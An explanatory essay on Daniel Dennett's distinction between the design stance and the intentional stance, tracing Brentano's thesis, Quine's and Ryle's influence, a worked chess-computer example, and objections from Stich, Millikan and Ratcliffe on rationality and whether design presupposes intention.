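# Dennett on function and intention, and whether the distinction fits a materialist view of mind

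## What is the puzzle about purpose, meaning and matter?

Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) was an American philosopher who taught for most of his career at Tufts University and wrote about minds, evolution and free will. As a materialist, he held that everything that exists, minds included, is physical or wholly fixed by what is physical. He also held that, besides describing a thing's physics, we can explain it well by asking what it and its parts are for, or by asking what it believes and wants. A cardiologist explains a heart valve by its purpose, and a chess player explains an opponent's move by what the opponent wants. Neither purposes nor beliefs appear in a physicist's list of particles and forces, and philosophers have long argued about whether a materialist is entitled to appeal to them.

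A smoke alarm illustrates the problem. In one common type, a speck of radioactive americium ionises the air between two metal plates, which lets a small current flow between them. Smoke particles soak up some of the ions, which reduces the current, and when it falls below a set level, a circuit sounds a horn. This physical description could continue down to the electrons without mentioning fire.

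The alarm also has a purpose, which is to wake people before a fire reaches them, and its noise has a meaning, roughly "there is a fire in here". Purpose and meaning each set a standard that the alarm can fail to meet. If the battery is flat and the alarm stays silent during a fire, it has failed to serve its purpose. If burnt toast sets it off, nothing has broken. The current dropped and the circuit responded as the engineers planned, but the signal is false because there is no fire. One reason to distinguish function from meaning is that a thing can work properly and still give a false signal.

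The laws of physics do not distinguish failure or error from success. A flat battery obeys the laws of electrochemistry just as a fresh one does. Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, illustrate this with a drinks machine that accepts US quarters but also some metal slugs. Someone who knew the machinery well enough could predict which slugs would work, and they would trip the detector by physical law just as quarters do. The device is a quarter-detector, rather than a quarter-or-slug-detector, because of the shared intention of the people who design, build, own and use it.

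For alarms and drinks machines that answer is comfortable, but it moves the question somewhere harder. The engineers' purposes are in their heads, and heads are physical too. If a brain is a lump of matter under the same laws as the alarm, where does the standard come from that makes one of its states a true belief and another a mistake? (Philosophers call the alarm's borrowed sort of meaning derived and the engineers' sort original, a contrast that Dennett came to reject.)

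Nature seems to contain meaning without any help from brains, since smoke means fire. Paul Grice, a British philosopher of language, called this natural meaning, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* explains how it differs from the meaning of a word. A person can use the word "fire" when nothing is burning, to speculate or to mislead. Smoke cannot misrepresent anything, because it naturally means only what it reliably occurs with. If smoke sometimes comes from toast, then it meant "fire or toast" all along. Anyone who tries to build thoughts out of such regularities faces the same problem. Crane (1998), in *Intentionality as the mark of the mental*, reports that causal theories of content, which attempt this, have had great difficulty accounting for misrepresentation.

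### Intentionality, intention and intensionality

Intentionality is the technical name for the property of being about something. A belief has this property, and the alarm's signal at least seems to. The content of a belief, desire or signal is what it is about, or what it represents as being so. Dennett and Haugeland point out that a belief can be about icebergs, but an iceberg is not about anything.

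Aboutness is a strange relation because, unlike sitting next to someone, it can hold even when its object does not exist. A person can want a two-ton diamond though no such stone exists or ever will, and people have believed in Poseidon. Dennett and Haugeland point out that the wisher already has the idea of the diamond but still lacks the diamond, so the object of the wish cannot be an idea in the wisher's head.

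"Intention" and "intentionality" are often confused. An intention, in the everyday sense, is a plan to act. Someone who intends to change the alarm's battery has an intention, and that state has intentionality because it is about the battery. The belief that the battery is flat is also about the battery, but it is not a plan. Dennett's "intentional" explanations appeal to contents of every sort, not only plans.

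Intensionality, with an s, is a feature of language. "Cicero" and "Tully" are two names for one Roman, so if Cicero was an orator, Tully was an orator. But swapping the names after "Tom believes that" can make a true sentence false. Tom may believe that Cicero denounced Catiline without believing that Tully did, because he has never heard the name "Tully". A phrase that makes swapping names unreliable like this creates an intensional context.

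Reports of belief are the standard example of intensionality (with an "s"), where swapping two names for the same thing can change whether a sentence is true. Cases in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy show that this property can occur without intentionality (with a "t"), which is being about something, and vice versa, so a blocked swap is not a reliable sign of a mind. "It is a natural law that" creates an intensional context, though laws of nature are not about anything. Conversely, anyone who saw the novelist Romain Gary also saw Émile Ajar, whether she knew it or not, because Ajar was Gary's pen name. Her seeing was of somebody, yet swapping the names keeps the sentence true. The biologist's phrase "selected for" also blocks the swap without mentioning a mind, so the difference between "intensional" and "intentional" matters in arguments about evolution.

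### Brentano's thesis

In *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* (1874), the philosopher Franz Brentano (1838–1917) tried to define psychology's subject matter by finding features that separate mental phenomena from physical ones. He proposed six, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Franz Brentano*. The one that lasted was direction toward an object: a judgment affirms or denies something, love is love of something, and desire is desire for something. He wrote that no physical phenomenon has anything like it.

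The view that English-speaking philosophers call Brentano's thesis is much stronger. As Dennett and Haugeland state it, aboutness is an irreducible feature of mental phenomena and nothing physical could have it, so mental phenomena are not a species of physical phenomena and the mind cannot be the brain.

Brentano himself probably did not intend his thesis as an argument against materialism. Moran (1996) argues in *Brentano's Thesis* that he never held materialism to be false, and Crane agrees in *Brentano on intentionality* that he did not use his criterion to refute it. By "physical phenomena" Brentano meant colours, sounds and warmth as they appear to us, so his contrast was between two sorts of appearance and had little to do with brains. Fréchette notes in *Brentano's Thesis (Revisited)* that the anti-materialist reading owes much to Roderick Chisholm, an American philosopher who in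 the 1950s restated the thesis as a claim about sentences. On Chisholm's version, nobody can paraphrase reports of belief and desire without using other words of that kind. W. V. Quine, the Harvard logician, adopted the thesis from Chisholm in *Word and Object* (1960), and Crane concludes that Quine had never read Brentano.

The problem lasted longer than the misreading. Quine accepted that intentional terms can be explained only by using other intentional terms. He chose to keep a purely physical picture of the world and treat talk of belief and desire as baseless. The alternative, as he saw it, was to treat such talk as indispensable, set up an independent science of it, and give up the physical picture.

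Neither option is attractive to a materialist who also thinks that people have beliefs, since the first gives up materialism and the second gives up most of psychology and economics. Dennett and Haugeland observe that behaviourist and physiological theories that were supposed to do without content repeatedly relied on it, for instance by defining the stimulus as the "perceived" stimulus and the response as the "intended" effect. Eliminative materialists, who deny that there are beliefs and desires, must also find another way to explain why the smoke alarm exists, because the usual explanation is that some engineers believed and wanted certain things.

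Still, Chisholm's argument from sentences to minds is weaker than it looks. Swapping one term for another that refers to the same thing can make a report of a thought false, but this is a fact about the report, and the same can happen with statements of natural law. At most, the argument shows that one vocabulary does not translate into another, not that the world contains two kinds of thing. Two difficulties remain that have nothing to do with grammar: thoughts can be about things that do not exist, and they can be false.

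### What a materialist might be claiming

"Materialism" covers several claims, and Brentano's thesis does not threaten them equally.

The most modest materialist claim is that there is no non-physical stuff, such as souls or vital spirits, and that a person's head contains nothing a chemist couldn't in principle find there. Someone could accept this and still think that the matter in brains has additional mental properties that physics does not settle.

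A stronger materialist claim is that the physical facts fix all the facts about minds, so two worlds alike in every physical detail could not differ in what anybody believes. (The usual term is that the mental "supervenes" on the physical.) Some of those physical facts may lie outside the brain or device in question. Suppose someone moves a smoke alarm from a bedroom to the backstage of a theatre, to confirm that the fog machine is running. The alarm's signal is now correct when fog sets it off and false when a small fire does, although nothing inside the alarm has changed. Its surroundings and users have changed, and for a materialist the facts about those are physical too.

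The most demanding claim is that facts about content can be defined in physical or functional terms. Functional terms describe a state by what causes it and what it causes. Someone would have to complete the sentence "a state is about fire if and only if..." without using "about", "means", "believes" or any related word. Fred Dretske, an American philosopher who tried to supply such a definition, described the job as learning to "bake a mental cake using only physical yeast and flour".

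Physical facts can fix whether something is the case even when it can't be defined in physical terms. What physically happens in and around an auction room fixes whether a painting has sold, but nobody could list in the language of physics everything that would count as a bid, from a nod to a click in an office in Zurich. So if Chisholm was right about vocabulary, his point counts against a definition but not against the other two claims.

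A materialist cannot quite stop there, however. It would be odd if the physical facts settled what people believe but nobody could explain how. Moran quotes the philosopher Hartry Field, who says that a materialist who takes belief to be a relation between people and propositions (the things that sentences state) must show that the relation is not irreducibly mental. Field wanted an explanation, and materialists disagree about whether anything less than a definition would provide one.

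### Dennett between Quine and Ryle

Dennett first met the problem as a student. In his first year at college he picked up a book by Quine in the mathematics library, read it through the night and decided to transfer to Harvard. In his autobiographical essay *Daniel Dennett*, he remembers thinking that Quine was "very, very interesting – but wrong". He arrived at Harvard in the autumn of 1960, just as Quine's *Word and Object* came out, and took the course in which Quine taught it. More than sixty years later he told an interviewer that the book's passage on Brentano "threw down the gauntlet" to him (Warburton, *Favorite Books*).

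Dennett still took a great deal from Quine, including naturalism, the view that philosophy has no standpoint prior to science from which to judge it. Williams and Barwich, in *Science as Intuition Pump*, quote Dennett's version, that accounts of our minds and language must be "continuous with, and harmonious with" the natural sciences. He also accepted Quine's doctrine of the indeterminacy of translation, which holds that two translations of a language could fit all the evidence and still disagree, with no further fact to make one of them right. Dennett thought he might be the only person who accepted it in its strongest form.

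Dennett did not accept Quine's verdict on belief and desire. He told Warburton that they agreed nobody was going to reduce intentional language to the language of physics or the mechanistic language of biology. Quine concluded that intentional language was baseless, while Dennett concluded that we don't have to reduce it and should work out the rules under which it operates.

Gilbert Ryle supervised Dennett's doctorate at Oxford, which Dennett finished in 1965. Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* was one of the few contemporary works of philosophy that Dennett had liked as a student, and it suited an idea he already held. He thought the meaning of a thought could not be a self-contained patch of "psychic paint" in the mind, but had to lie in what the thought disposes its owner to do. While trying to see how Ryle's account could succeed with so little about inner workings, Dennett arrived at a distinction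 between the person and the person's parts. Understanding English and signing a contract are things a person does, not things a brain or a hand does. Yet something below the level of the person must make understanding possible. It cannot be a clerk in the head who reads the brain's messages and files them by content, because the clerk's understanding would then need explaining too. When a medical student drew him some neurons, Dennett guessed that networks of them could learn by a process rather like evolution, and he thought this could remove the need for a clerk.

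In the second part of *Daniel Dennett*, Dennett later described himself as what results when you "cross Quine with Ryle and add some cognitive science". This mixture puts him in an unusual position on the materialist claims. He rejected non-physical stuff and denied that content reduces to physics, yet he also called his early theory of content functionalist. His critics have asked ever since how far a functional account of content differs from the definition that Chisholm and Quine thought impossible.

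The thesis became his first book, *Content and Consciousness* (1969), whose title gives the order in which he thought the subjects must come. In *An Overview of my Work in Philosophy*, Dennett (2010) says that content is the more fundamental of the two, and that a theory of consciousness, the felt side of mental life, has to build on a theory of content. By his own account, he took about a decade to get the theory of content clear. In his 1971 paper "Intentional Systems", which he came to regard as the basic move of his career, he asked how describing a thing in terms of its physics, its design, or its beliefs and desires helps a person predict its behavior.

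## How does Dennett separate functional design from intentional content?

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, describes three strategies, which he calls stances, for predicting what a chess-playing computer will do next. He treats the choice between them as practical. The same person can use all three on one machine without inconsistency, and Dennett suggests that an opponent, a redesigner and a repairman would each have reason to prefer a different one.

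### Three ways to predict a machine

A person taking the physical stance predicts what a thing will do from its physical state and the laws of nature. Predicting a computer's chess move this way would mean tracing the electrical effects of each keypress through the machine to its printed reply. Dennett thinks this would work in principle, but a computer has far too many parts for anyone to do it. In practice, people take the physical stance toward a computer when the trouble is simple and easy to find, such as a missing plug or a flood. The predictor assumes only that the laws hold and that she has the facts right. She can still predict what a damaged machine will do, because the damage is part of its physical state.

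From the design stance, the predictor ignores what a thing is made of and relies on knowing what its parts are for. A radio engineer, for example, reads a wiring diagram of resistors and transistors and predicts what the circuit will do by assuming that each part performs its task. The parts can be large or small, depending on how much detail the predictor wants. A chess computer can be described as a strategy-generator joined to a consequence-tester, as a collection of multipliers and dividers, or as a mass of transistors and switches.

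Such predictions often take very little effort. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, points out that almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring by glancing at it, without knowing whether it runs on a spring, a battery or sunlight. But the prediction holds only while the clock works. Predicting what it will do when full of liquid helium requires physics. Only the physical stance can predict a malfunction, unless an engineer planned it as part of the design.

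By 1971, according to Dennett, the best chess computers had become too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance. An opponent could still use the intentional stance, which meant working out the best move and expecting the computer to play it. To do this, she needs to know the computer's goals (checkmate, winning pieces), the rules that constrain it, and the information it has, including any misinformation. She then assumes that the machine will work as designed and that the design is optimal, so it will choose the most rational move. Rationality here means only optimal design relative to some goals and constraints.

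The extra assumption adds another way for the prediction to be wrong. Besides breaking down, the computer may work perfectly and still play badly because its programmers left a weakness in it. The prediction may also fail because several moves are equally good, or because the predictor is a weaker player than the computer and misses the best one.

### One position from all three stances

Dennett does not work through a particular position, but a simple one shows how the predictions come apart. The computer has a king, a rook and three pawns. Its king stands on the back row behind the pawns, which block its way forward, and the rook guards that row. The opponent has a king, a rook, three pawns and a knight, and the knight stands undefended where the computer's rook can take it. If the rook leaves the back row to do so, the opponent's rook can come down the board and give checkmate. (For readers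 with a chess set: the computer is White, to move, with king g1, rook a1 and pawns f2, g2 and h2, against king g8, rook e8, knight a5 and pawns f7, g7 and h7.)

Someone taking the intentional stance supposes that the computer wants to win and knows where the pieces are. Seventeen moves are legal, and five of them, including capturing the knight, would let the opponent checkmate at once. A rational player would avoid those five, so the computer should leave the knight alone. It might well push a pawn to give its king an escape square, but the intentional stance isn't enough to predict which pawn.

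Now suppose the predictor has read the program, which tries each legal move on an internal board, adds up the value of the pieces, and picks the move that leaves it furthest ahead, without considering the opponent's reply. Taking the knight gains three points and no other move gains anything, so a predictor using the design stance expects the computer to take the knight and lose. The intentional prediction fails because the program is poorly designed for winning at chess, even though every part of the machine has performed its function.

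Suppose instead that a damaged memory chip returns zero whenever the program looks up the value of a knight. All seventeen moves now tie, and the computer plays whichever comes first on its list. Nobody could predict this from the program alone, but a technician who knew the state of the chip could predict it by tracing the effects of the damage through the circuits. If the first move on the list happens to be a pawn move, the computer will do just what a sensible player would have done, but only because that move came first.

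According to Vermaas, Carrara and colleagues (2010), in *The Design Stance and Its Artefacts*, people tend to switch stances from physics to design, and from design to beliefs and desires, because each change makes prediction more efficient. People switch back when the predictions turn out to be inaccurate.

### Purposes without beliefs

Dennett holds that purposes enter at the design stance, not only at the intentional stance. All design-stance predictions rely on the notion of function, which he calls "purpose-relative or teleological" because it explains a part by what the part is for. A chess computer calculates moves, hums and warms the room, and physically, none of these effects has a special status. Calculating is the processor's function, and heating a side effect, only relative to the purpose of playing chess. A computer that played chess but stayed cool would not be malfunctioning.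 Dennett also denies that every diagram of a machine describes its design, since a diagram can show where the parts are without showing what any of them does for the whole.

The design stance doesn't require attributing content to a system. To predict that a typewriter's bell will ring near the margin, a typist needs to know what the bell is for, but she needn't assume that the typewriter has any information, true or false, about where the margin is. Someone playing chess against a computer does have to assume something like this about the computer.

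Dennett thinks that anyone who explains a chess computer's move by the information it possesses is already using an intentional notion, even though storing information sounds less mental than believing something. He imagines a sheik who owns the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* but knows no English. The sheik may in some sense possess the information in it, but he can't use it to decide anything. The chess computer has to possess information in a stronger sense, one in which the information bears on what it does. Dennett calls this "epistemic possession" and describes it as an analogue of belief.

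A change to the chess example shows why the notion is needed. In the new version, the computer has a better program, which does consider the opponent's reply, but a careless operator enters the opponent's rook one square to the side, on f8, where it is stuck behind its own pawn. In the position as entered, the knight is safe to take, so the computer takes it and loses. No part has broken, and the program chose a good move for the position it was given. The natural explanation of the blunder is that the computer had false information about where the rook was.

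Dennett says it is then a small step to call the information beliefs and the goals desires. Anyone who dislikes these words can use "belief-analogues" or "Intentional whatnots" without changing the prediction. He counts a system as intentional if ascribing beliefs and desires to it helps explain and predict what it does. This definition does not specify whether the system is conscious, what it is made of, or whether it "really" believes anything.

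### How to ascribe beliefs and desires

A chess computer is an easy case because everybody knows its goal and the rules. For people and animals, the predictor must decide which beliefs and desires to ascribe. *True Believers*, later the second chapter of Dennett's *The Intentional Stance* (1987), gives a method for this. The predictor first decides to treat the thing as a rational agent, then works out what beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. Finally, the predictor assumes that it will act to further its goals in light of its beliefs, and predicts its behavior accordingly.

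Dennett gives some working rules for deciding which beliefs an agent ought to have. People normally come to know about what they have been exposed to, so someone who watched a gun being loaded will have trouble persuading anyone that he didn't know it was loaded. But they learn only what matters to them. Few people in a room could give the ratio of spectacle-wearers to trouser-wearers, though all of them could easily find out. The predictor therefore assumes that the agent believes all the truths that are relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. A false belief needs a special explanation, which will consist mostly of true beliefs. For example, a man who mistakenly believes that there is a snake on the barstool still has the true beliefs that he is in a bar and that he seems to see a snake.

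The predictor starts with a short list of desires that need no further justification, including desires for survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain. The predictor then derives desires for whatever the agent takes to be a means to these ends. Language allows desires that nobody could otherwise confidently ascribe, such as a desire for a two-egg mushroom omelette with half a bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy.

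The assumption of rationality connects beliefs and desires to behaviour. In an example from *Intentional Systems*, a mouse can see a cat waiting at the mousehole on its left and cheese at the one on its right. Most people would predict that the mouse will go right, and they don't need to know anything about its brain or about maze experiments to do so. But they do assume that if the mouse believes there is a cat to the left, and that it had better not go left if there is, it will conclude that it had better not go left. Without that assumption, the same beliefs would be compatible with the mouse running straight at the cat, so ascribing them would predict nothing.

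Predictions from the intentional stance are often approximate. A typical chess position allows many legal moves, but perhaps half a dozen are worth considering, so the stance narrows the options even when it can't identify the exact move. It must also improve on what the predictor already knew. Dennett imagines someone who ascribes to a lectern the belief that it is at the centre of the civilised world and the desire to stay there. The lectern does stay there, but everybody already knew it would, and the person made up the belief and desire to fit.

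### Why expect good design on another planet?

If the intentional stance depends on assuming that a thing is well designed, what justifies the assumption when nobody designed the thing? Dennett answers by imagining visitors to a distant planet who find things that move about, multiply, decay and seem to react to events, but are otherwise as unlike human beings as one likes. If the visitors have reason to think that natural selection shaped these creatures, they can assume that the creatures mostly respond to common events in ways that help them survive and reproduce.

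Starting from the environment, the visitors can then identify what is dangerous and what is helpful to creatures with that constitution, estimate which goals would serve the creatures' needs, and ask which information would be useful for pursuing those goals. This gives them a provisional list of desires and beliefs with which to predict behaviour. The desires and beliefs on the list depend on each other, because an action shows that a creature believes there is danger only if it wants to avoid danger, and shows that it wants to avoid danger only if it believes there is some. Dennett accepts this circularity and grounds the whole set in the creatures' needs, the regularities in their behaviour and a faith that natural selection has designed them well.

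Dennett admits that this is a kind of anthropomorphism, but he thinks it is harmless. The visitors don't have to assume that the creatures sleep, listen, copulate or enjoy anything that people enjoy. They use only the categories of rationality, perception and action, and the creatures might perceive by radar.

Predicting behavior this way would teach the visitors little about how the creatures work inside. Dennett gives the example that if someone asks a thousand American mathematicians what seven times five is, more than nine hundred will say thirty-five. The prediction is safe, but it rests on arithmetic and on the fact that people are designed well enough to get the answer right and to want to. It would hold equally for any Martians we could talk to, and its success confirms no theory about how brains multiply.

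Dennett says that intentional explanations rely on a "loan of intelligence". A scientist who calls some event in the brain a message has in effect assumed a reader in the head who understands it, and she still has to replace that reader with mechanisms that understand nothing. Intelligence has to be explained by design, and the design by natural selection. Such an explanation starts with the intentional stance, but a theory that stops there leaves intelligence unexplained.

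### Stich's objection from irrationality

People forget things, contradict themselves and do sums badly. The American philosopher Stephen Stich thought this was fatal to an account built on ideal rationality. In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, first published in 1981, Stich (2011) argues that if we replaced our ordinary notion of belief with Dennett's, we could no longer describe our own mistakes.

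One of Stich's examples is a boy at a lemonade stand who gives a customer two cents too little in change. Dennett had said in 1971 that when a prediction fails, we first adjust our view of what the person knows or wants, and only later question his rationality. A customer who followed that advice would wonder whether the boy believed that a quarter was worth 23 cents or was trying to cheat. Stich says, surely correctly, that most people would first assume the boy was not yet very good at arithmetic.

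Another example, about blame, involves Oscar, a safety engineer who fails to stop an operation that leads to an explosion. His data logically entailed an equation that any competent engineer would recognise as a sign of trouble. But proving the entailment took a new theorem, which a Cambridge professor found six months after the accident. Oscar has an excellent excuse, since nobody could have expected him to believe the equation. An ideally rational Oscar would have believed everything that followed from his data, including the equation.

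Stich also attacks the appeal to evolution. Natural selection favours beliefs that help an organism survive and reproduce, and false ones sometimes do that better. An animal that falls ill after one meal and then avoids all similar food may acquire many false beliefs about poison, but they do it little harm if there is plenty else to eat. Even a way of thinking that usually gives true answers may be logically invalid. Dennett could reply that "rational" simply means "favoured by natural selection". But then, Stich argues, we would have to study an organism's physiology, environment and history to know what it ought to believe, and the intentional stance was meant to spare us that work.

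In one of his replies, in *Intentional Systems*, Dennett considers weakening the definition of belief to allow for some error, and compares this to adding an "Official Tolerance Rule" to chess. If a population of poor players made an average of three illegal moves a game without noticing, we would say that they were playing chess and missing some violations, not that they were playing a different game that allows three illegal moves. Dennett likewise thinks that people do not follow a special logic that permits contradictions. To predict their actual errors, one should describe their design or physics instead of their beliefs.

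*True Believers* treats perfect rationality as only a starting point, which the predictor "revises downward as circumstances dictate". When someone is deceiving himself or seems to hold contradictory beliefs, Dennett says, there may be no fact of the matter about exactly what that person believes. In a later passage that Stich quotes, Dennett grants that everyone's predictions draw on learned generalisations about how people think, but insists that these are "laid over a fundamental generative and normative framework". Stich finds this softer position more plausible but doubts that the framework is needed. He thinks we measure other people's beliefs against our own habits of thought, so only bizarre mistakes, not familiar ones, leave us unsure what someone believes.

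The objection succeeds against the strong claim that believers must be ideally rational, but it is weaker against the claim that they must be rational on the whole. We can say that the boy subtracted wrongly only because we credit him with knowing what coins are, what he charges and that he owes change. If nothing he did with the coins made sense in light of anything else, we would have no grounds for calling it bad arithmetic. How much rationality is enough remains unsettled, and Datteri (2026) describes a continuing debate about whether everyday talk of minds assumes rationality at all. Evidence in that debate includes Wason's selection task, in which people choose which cards to turn over to test a simple rule, and often choose wrongly.

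### A difference of kind or of degree?

Dennett later drew the two stances closer together. He called the intentional stance a limiting case of the design stance, in which the predictor makes a single assumption about the design, that it is optimal. In *Intentional Systems Theory* (2007), he called it a subspecies of the design stance, which treats the designed thing as an agent. (Whether the design stance in turn presupposes a designer with beliefs is a separate dispute, and Vermaas and colleagues find support for both answers in his writings.)

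There is a good case that the difference is one of degree. Dennett already held in 1971 that as we find more flaws in a creature's reasoning, we gradually give up the assumption that it is rational and end up predicting from the design stance. Ordinary remarks about chess players often fall in between. Stich cites Dennett's example "He'll forget all about your knight after you move the queen", which ascribes knowledge to a player but relies on a known weakness in how he thinks. Dennett regarded such predictions as loose generalisations that, with rigorous support, would become predictions from design or physics.

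The things we predict also seem to form a series. Dennett starts with a thermostat, to which someone might ascribe half a dozen beliefs about a room and a boiler. Ascribing these beliefs is generous, since the same device could control the water level in a tank. But suppose engineers give it ears, an eye that can recognise shivering people, enough geography to conclude that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to buy its own fuel. Each addition makes it harder to move the device to another job without changing its insides, and more reasonable to say that its states are about heat and about this room.

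Yet optimal design is not enough for content. There is no point in asking what even an optimally designed corkscrew believes about the bottle, and no improvement to it would require us to say how it represents the world. We do need to say this about the computer with the misplaced rook to describe its error, because it went wrong although its parts were working and its program chose well.

It is less clear that content is independent of design in any special way. Dennett imagines two robots that act just like a woman called Mary, one by copying her internal processes and the other by running a different program. Someone taking the intentional stance would ascribe the same beliefs to all three, so having those beliefs does not require any particular program. But one chess program can also run on many different circuits, and nobody concludes from this that programs and circuits belong to different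 realms.

"Subspecies" is therefore a better word than "limiting case", because a subspecies can have features that the rest of its species lacks. The intentional stance has such a feature, since it ascribes information that may be false. Dennett can accept this and still claim that there is "no magic moment" on the way from the thermostat to us when real representation begins.

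## Which is more basic, the design stance or the intentional stance?

If the intentional stance is a kind of design stance, we should be able to say what a thing is designed to do without mentioning anybody's beliefs or desires. Dennett needs this because he wants to explain minds by the design of brains, and the design of brains by natural selection. But "design" ordinarily refers to what engineers do. If a heart valve counts as designed only because we imagine an engineer who wanted blood to flow one way, then the explanation of minds already presupposes a mind, and a materialist who relies on it is arguing in a circle.

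Some kinds of dependence are harmless. Doctors detect a fever by reading a thermometer, but the thermometer doesn't cause the fever. Likewise, a biologist may work out what an organ does by asking what a clever engineer would have wanted there, even though the organ did its work long before there were any engineers. The argument becomes circular only if design can't exist without intentions, or if "design" can't be defined without referring to them.

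### Millikan's argument from prediction

Ruth Garrett Millikan, in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind* (2000), argues that the design stance is more basic than the intentional stance. She stresses that a prediction from the design stance starts from what a thing was designed to do, which may differ from what it does. For example, a clothes dryer comes with a circuit diagram because its circuits may one day stop matching the diagram.

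In his "limiting case" remark, Dennett treats rationality as optimal design, but Millikan replies that a thing can have an excellent design without being rational. Tortoises grow shells and pull their heads in when there is danger, and this has worked so well that they have outlasted nearly every other largish kind of animal. But tortoises and crocodiles are not clever. They get by with a few simple tricks that work in most situations, so they don't need to notice much about their situation. A rational animal has many different responses and fits them to its wider circumstances. It might run from the sound of a snapped twig one time but stay the next, because it has just seen its own young in the bushes.

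So some well-designed things are not rational. Millikan also argues, from what justifies our predictions, that nothing is rational without a design. Suppose someone watches an unfamiliar animal for an hour and finds that everything it does makes sense given its needs. She expects its next action to make sense too, but on Millikan's argument the behaviour she has seen doesn't justify this expectation by itself. Dennett allows that many different mechanisms could produce rational behaviour, and Millikan points out that there must be many more that would produce apparently rational behaviour for an hour and then stop.

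Millikan compares predicting that an animal will go on behaving rationally to looking at one corner of a sheet of paper, where the ink marks resemble the odd layout of streets around a friend's house in Stockholm. We have good reason to expect the rest of the sheet to resemble the rest of Stockholm if somebody drew the marks as a map, but none if they are accidental. She thinks we make a similar inference about the animal. Its behaviour so far is good evidence that it was designed to be rational, and if it was, it will probably go on behaving rationally.

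Design also explains the behaviour, which a summary of the behaviour can't do. If all the boys in a room were born on weekdays and Johnny is one of them, we have reason to believe that he was born on a weekday, but we haven't explained why he was. Similarly, saying that an animal's actions fit a rational pattern doesn't explain why they do. According to Millikan, they fit because natural selection favoured rationality in the animal's ancestors.

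She grants that an accident could, just barely, produce a frog that flicked its tongue at flies at the right angle. A whole repertoire of sensible behaviour is far less likely to arise by accident. If we knew that a creature had behaved sensibly only by luck, we would be foolish to count on its continuing. (Philosophers have imagined such a creature, called Swampman, whom a bolt of lightning assembles into an exact copy of a living person.)

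According to Vermaas and colleagues, Dennett accepted Millikan's conclusion that the intentional stance rests on the design stance. He had already moved in this direction in a reply to the philosopher Jonathan Bennett. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993), Bennett asked what justifies predicting an animal's new responses from those already observed. He suggested that the justification might be a hypothesis about how the animal evolved or what it had learned, and Dennett agreed in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality* (1993).

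Millikan's argument convincingly explains why predictions from the intentional stance succeed, but it is less convincing as an account of what rationality is. If engineers opened up a creature that had formed by accident and found circuits that would keep it acting sensibly in new situations, they would have good grounds for predicting that it would, even though they knew the circuits had come together by chance. The prediction is safe because the creature has a lasting mechanism, and a history of design matters because it is usually the best evidence for one. Millikan could answer that such an accident is too improbable to worry about, which is good enough for a materialist who wants to know how existing minds came about.

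The argument does not require people to know about this history. Long before Darwin, people predicted what their neighbours would do by relying on the past success of such predictions. The argument also does not settle where design comes from. Programmers, who had beliefs and desires, designed the chess computer. Millikan thinks natural selection designed everything that behaves rationally, either directly or by designing its designer. Her view therefore requires at least one case of design without a designer.

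### How definite are our beliefs?

The order of the stances also affects whether there is always a fact about what someone believes. Millikan takes Dennett to put the intentional stance first, and she thinks this is why he follows Quine in holding that sometimes there is no such fact. We have to ascribe beliefs and desires together, and two complete sets might fit all the evidence equally well, like Quine's rival translations. If we could discover functions only by ascribing beliefs and desires to nature, functions would be indefinite in the same way.

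Millikan answers that natural selection involves nothing like beliefs. Even if we say that nature wanted a creature to see, saying that it also believed a lens would do the job adds nothing to the fact that lenses helped animals see. Without beliefs to adjust against desires, there are no rival combinations of the two. Our evidence about which traits natural selection favoured, and why, is often poor, but as Millikan points out, that doesn't make the history itself indefinite.

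She accepts that some functions are indefinite, but thinks the problem stays local. A peacock's tail is a compromise between flying and attracting a mate, so its shape isn't the best one for either job. Thoughts can be indefinite in a similar way. People are good at recognising one another by their faces, but this ability depends on faces being different. If a man has met identical twins and taken them for one person, he has a single thought about two people, and there may be no fact about which twin it concerns, but his beliefs about everyone else are unaffected.

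Explaining function by a history of selection works well for tails and for the ability to recognise faces, but it is harder to extend to most of what people believe. Natural selection may have given a man the ability to keep track of his neighbours, but it never favoured his belief that the woman next door is careless rather than dishonest, which he learned for himself. Millikan answers that learning also works by design, and tunes our states to represent particular things. If so, a history of selection can settle what he believes only with a detailed account of learning.

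### Ratcliffe's comparison with Kant

In 2001 the philosopher Matthew Ratcliffe argued for the opposite order. In a passage that Vermaas and colleagues quote, he calls Dennett's view of nature as designed "simply unthinkable without a pre-conditional intentional stance". His claim is about concepts, not only about how biologists make discoveries. A physical description of a wing can cover lift and drag without mentioning a purpose. To see the wing as being for flight, Ratcliffe thinks, a biologist has to interpret nature as a designer that had some reason to produce it. Dennett then uses the idea of design to explain how there can be reasons at all. (Jerry Fodor, another critic, argued more simply that the very concept of design requires a designer.)

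Dennett's writings give Ratcliffe a good deal of support. Dennett compares biology to reverse engineering, in which someone takes a device apart to reconstruct its makers' reasons. In his 1993 article, he also rejected Jon Ringen's claim that biologists can say what a trait was selected for without using intentional language. He likewise rejected the view, which he attributed to Bennett, that one can ascribe beliefs to an organism without assumptions about how it evolved. He concluded that biology and psychology use a single sort of explanation. On this account each stance seems to presuppose the other, so neither could be more basic.

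Ratcliffe concludes that Dennett more or less repeats what Immanuel Kant wrote about living things in the *Critique of Judgement* (1790). According to Cohen's *A Kantian Stance on Teleology in Biology* (2007), Kant held that organisms give natural science its basis for talking about purposes, but that science must still explain organisms mechanically, because only mechanical explanation gives scientific knowledge. On one common reading, Kant reconciles these claims by treating purpose as a guide to research. We study an eye by judging it as if some intelligence had made it for seeing, but we aren't entitled to assert that one did. Kant could accept this because he wasn't trying to explain the mind by natural purposes. Dennett is, but if purposes are something that minds contribute when they judge, they depend on minds and so can't explain them. Ratcliffe therefore thinks that Dennett's naturalism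 fails.

Ratcliffe's objection would prove too much if it relied only on how we acquire the concept of design. Most people learn what a pump is from pumps that somebody built, and then understand that the heart is one, but hearts pumped blood before anybody built a pump. Ratcliffe needs the stronger claim that to have a function just is to be interpretable as the work of a designer.

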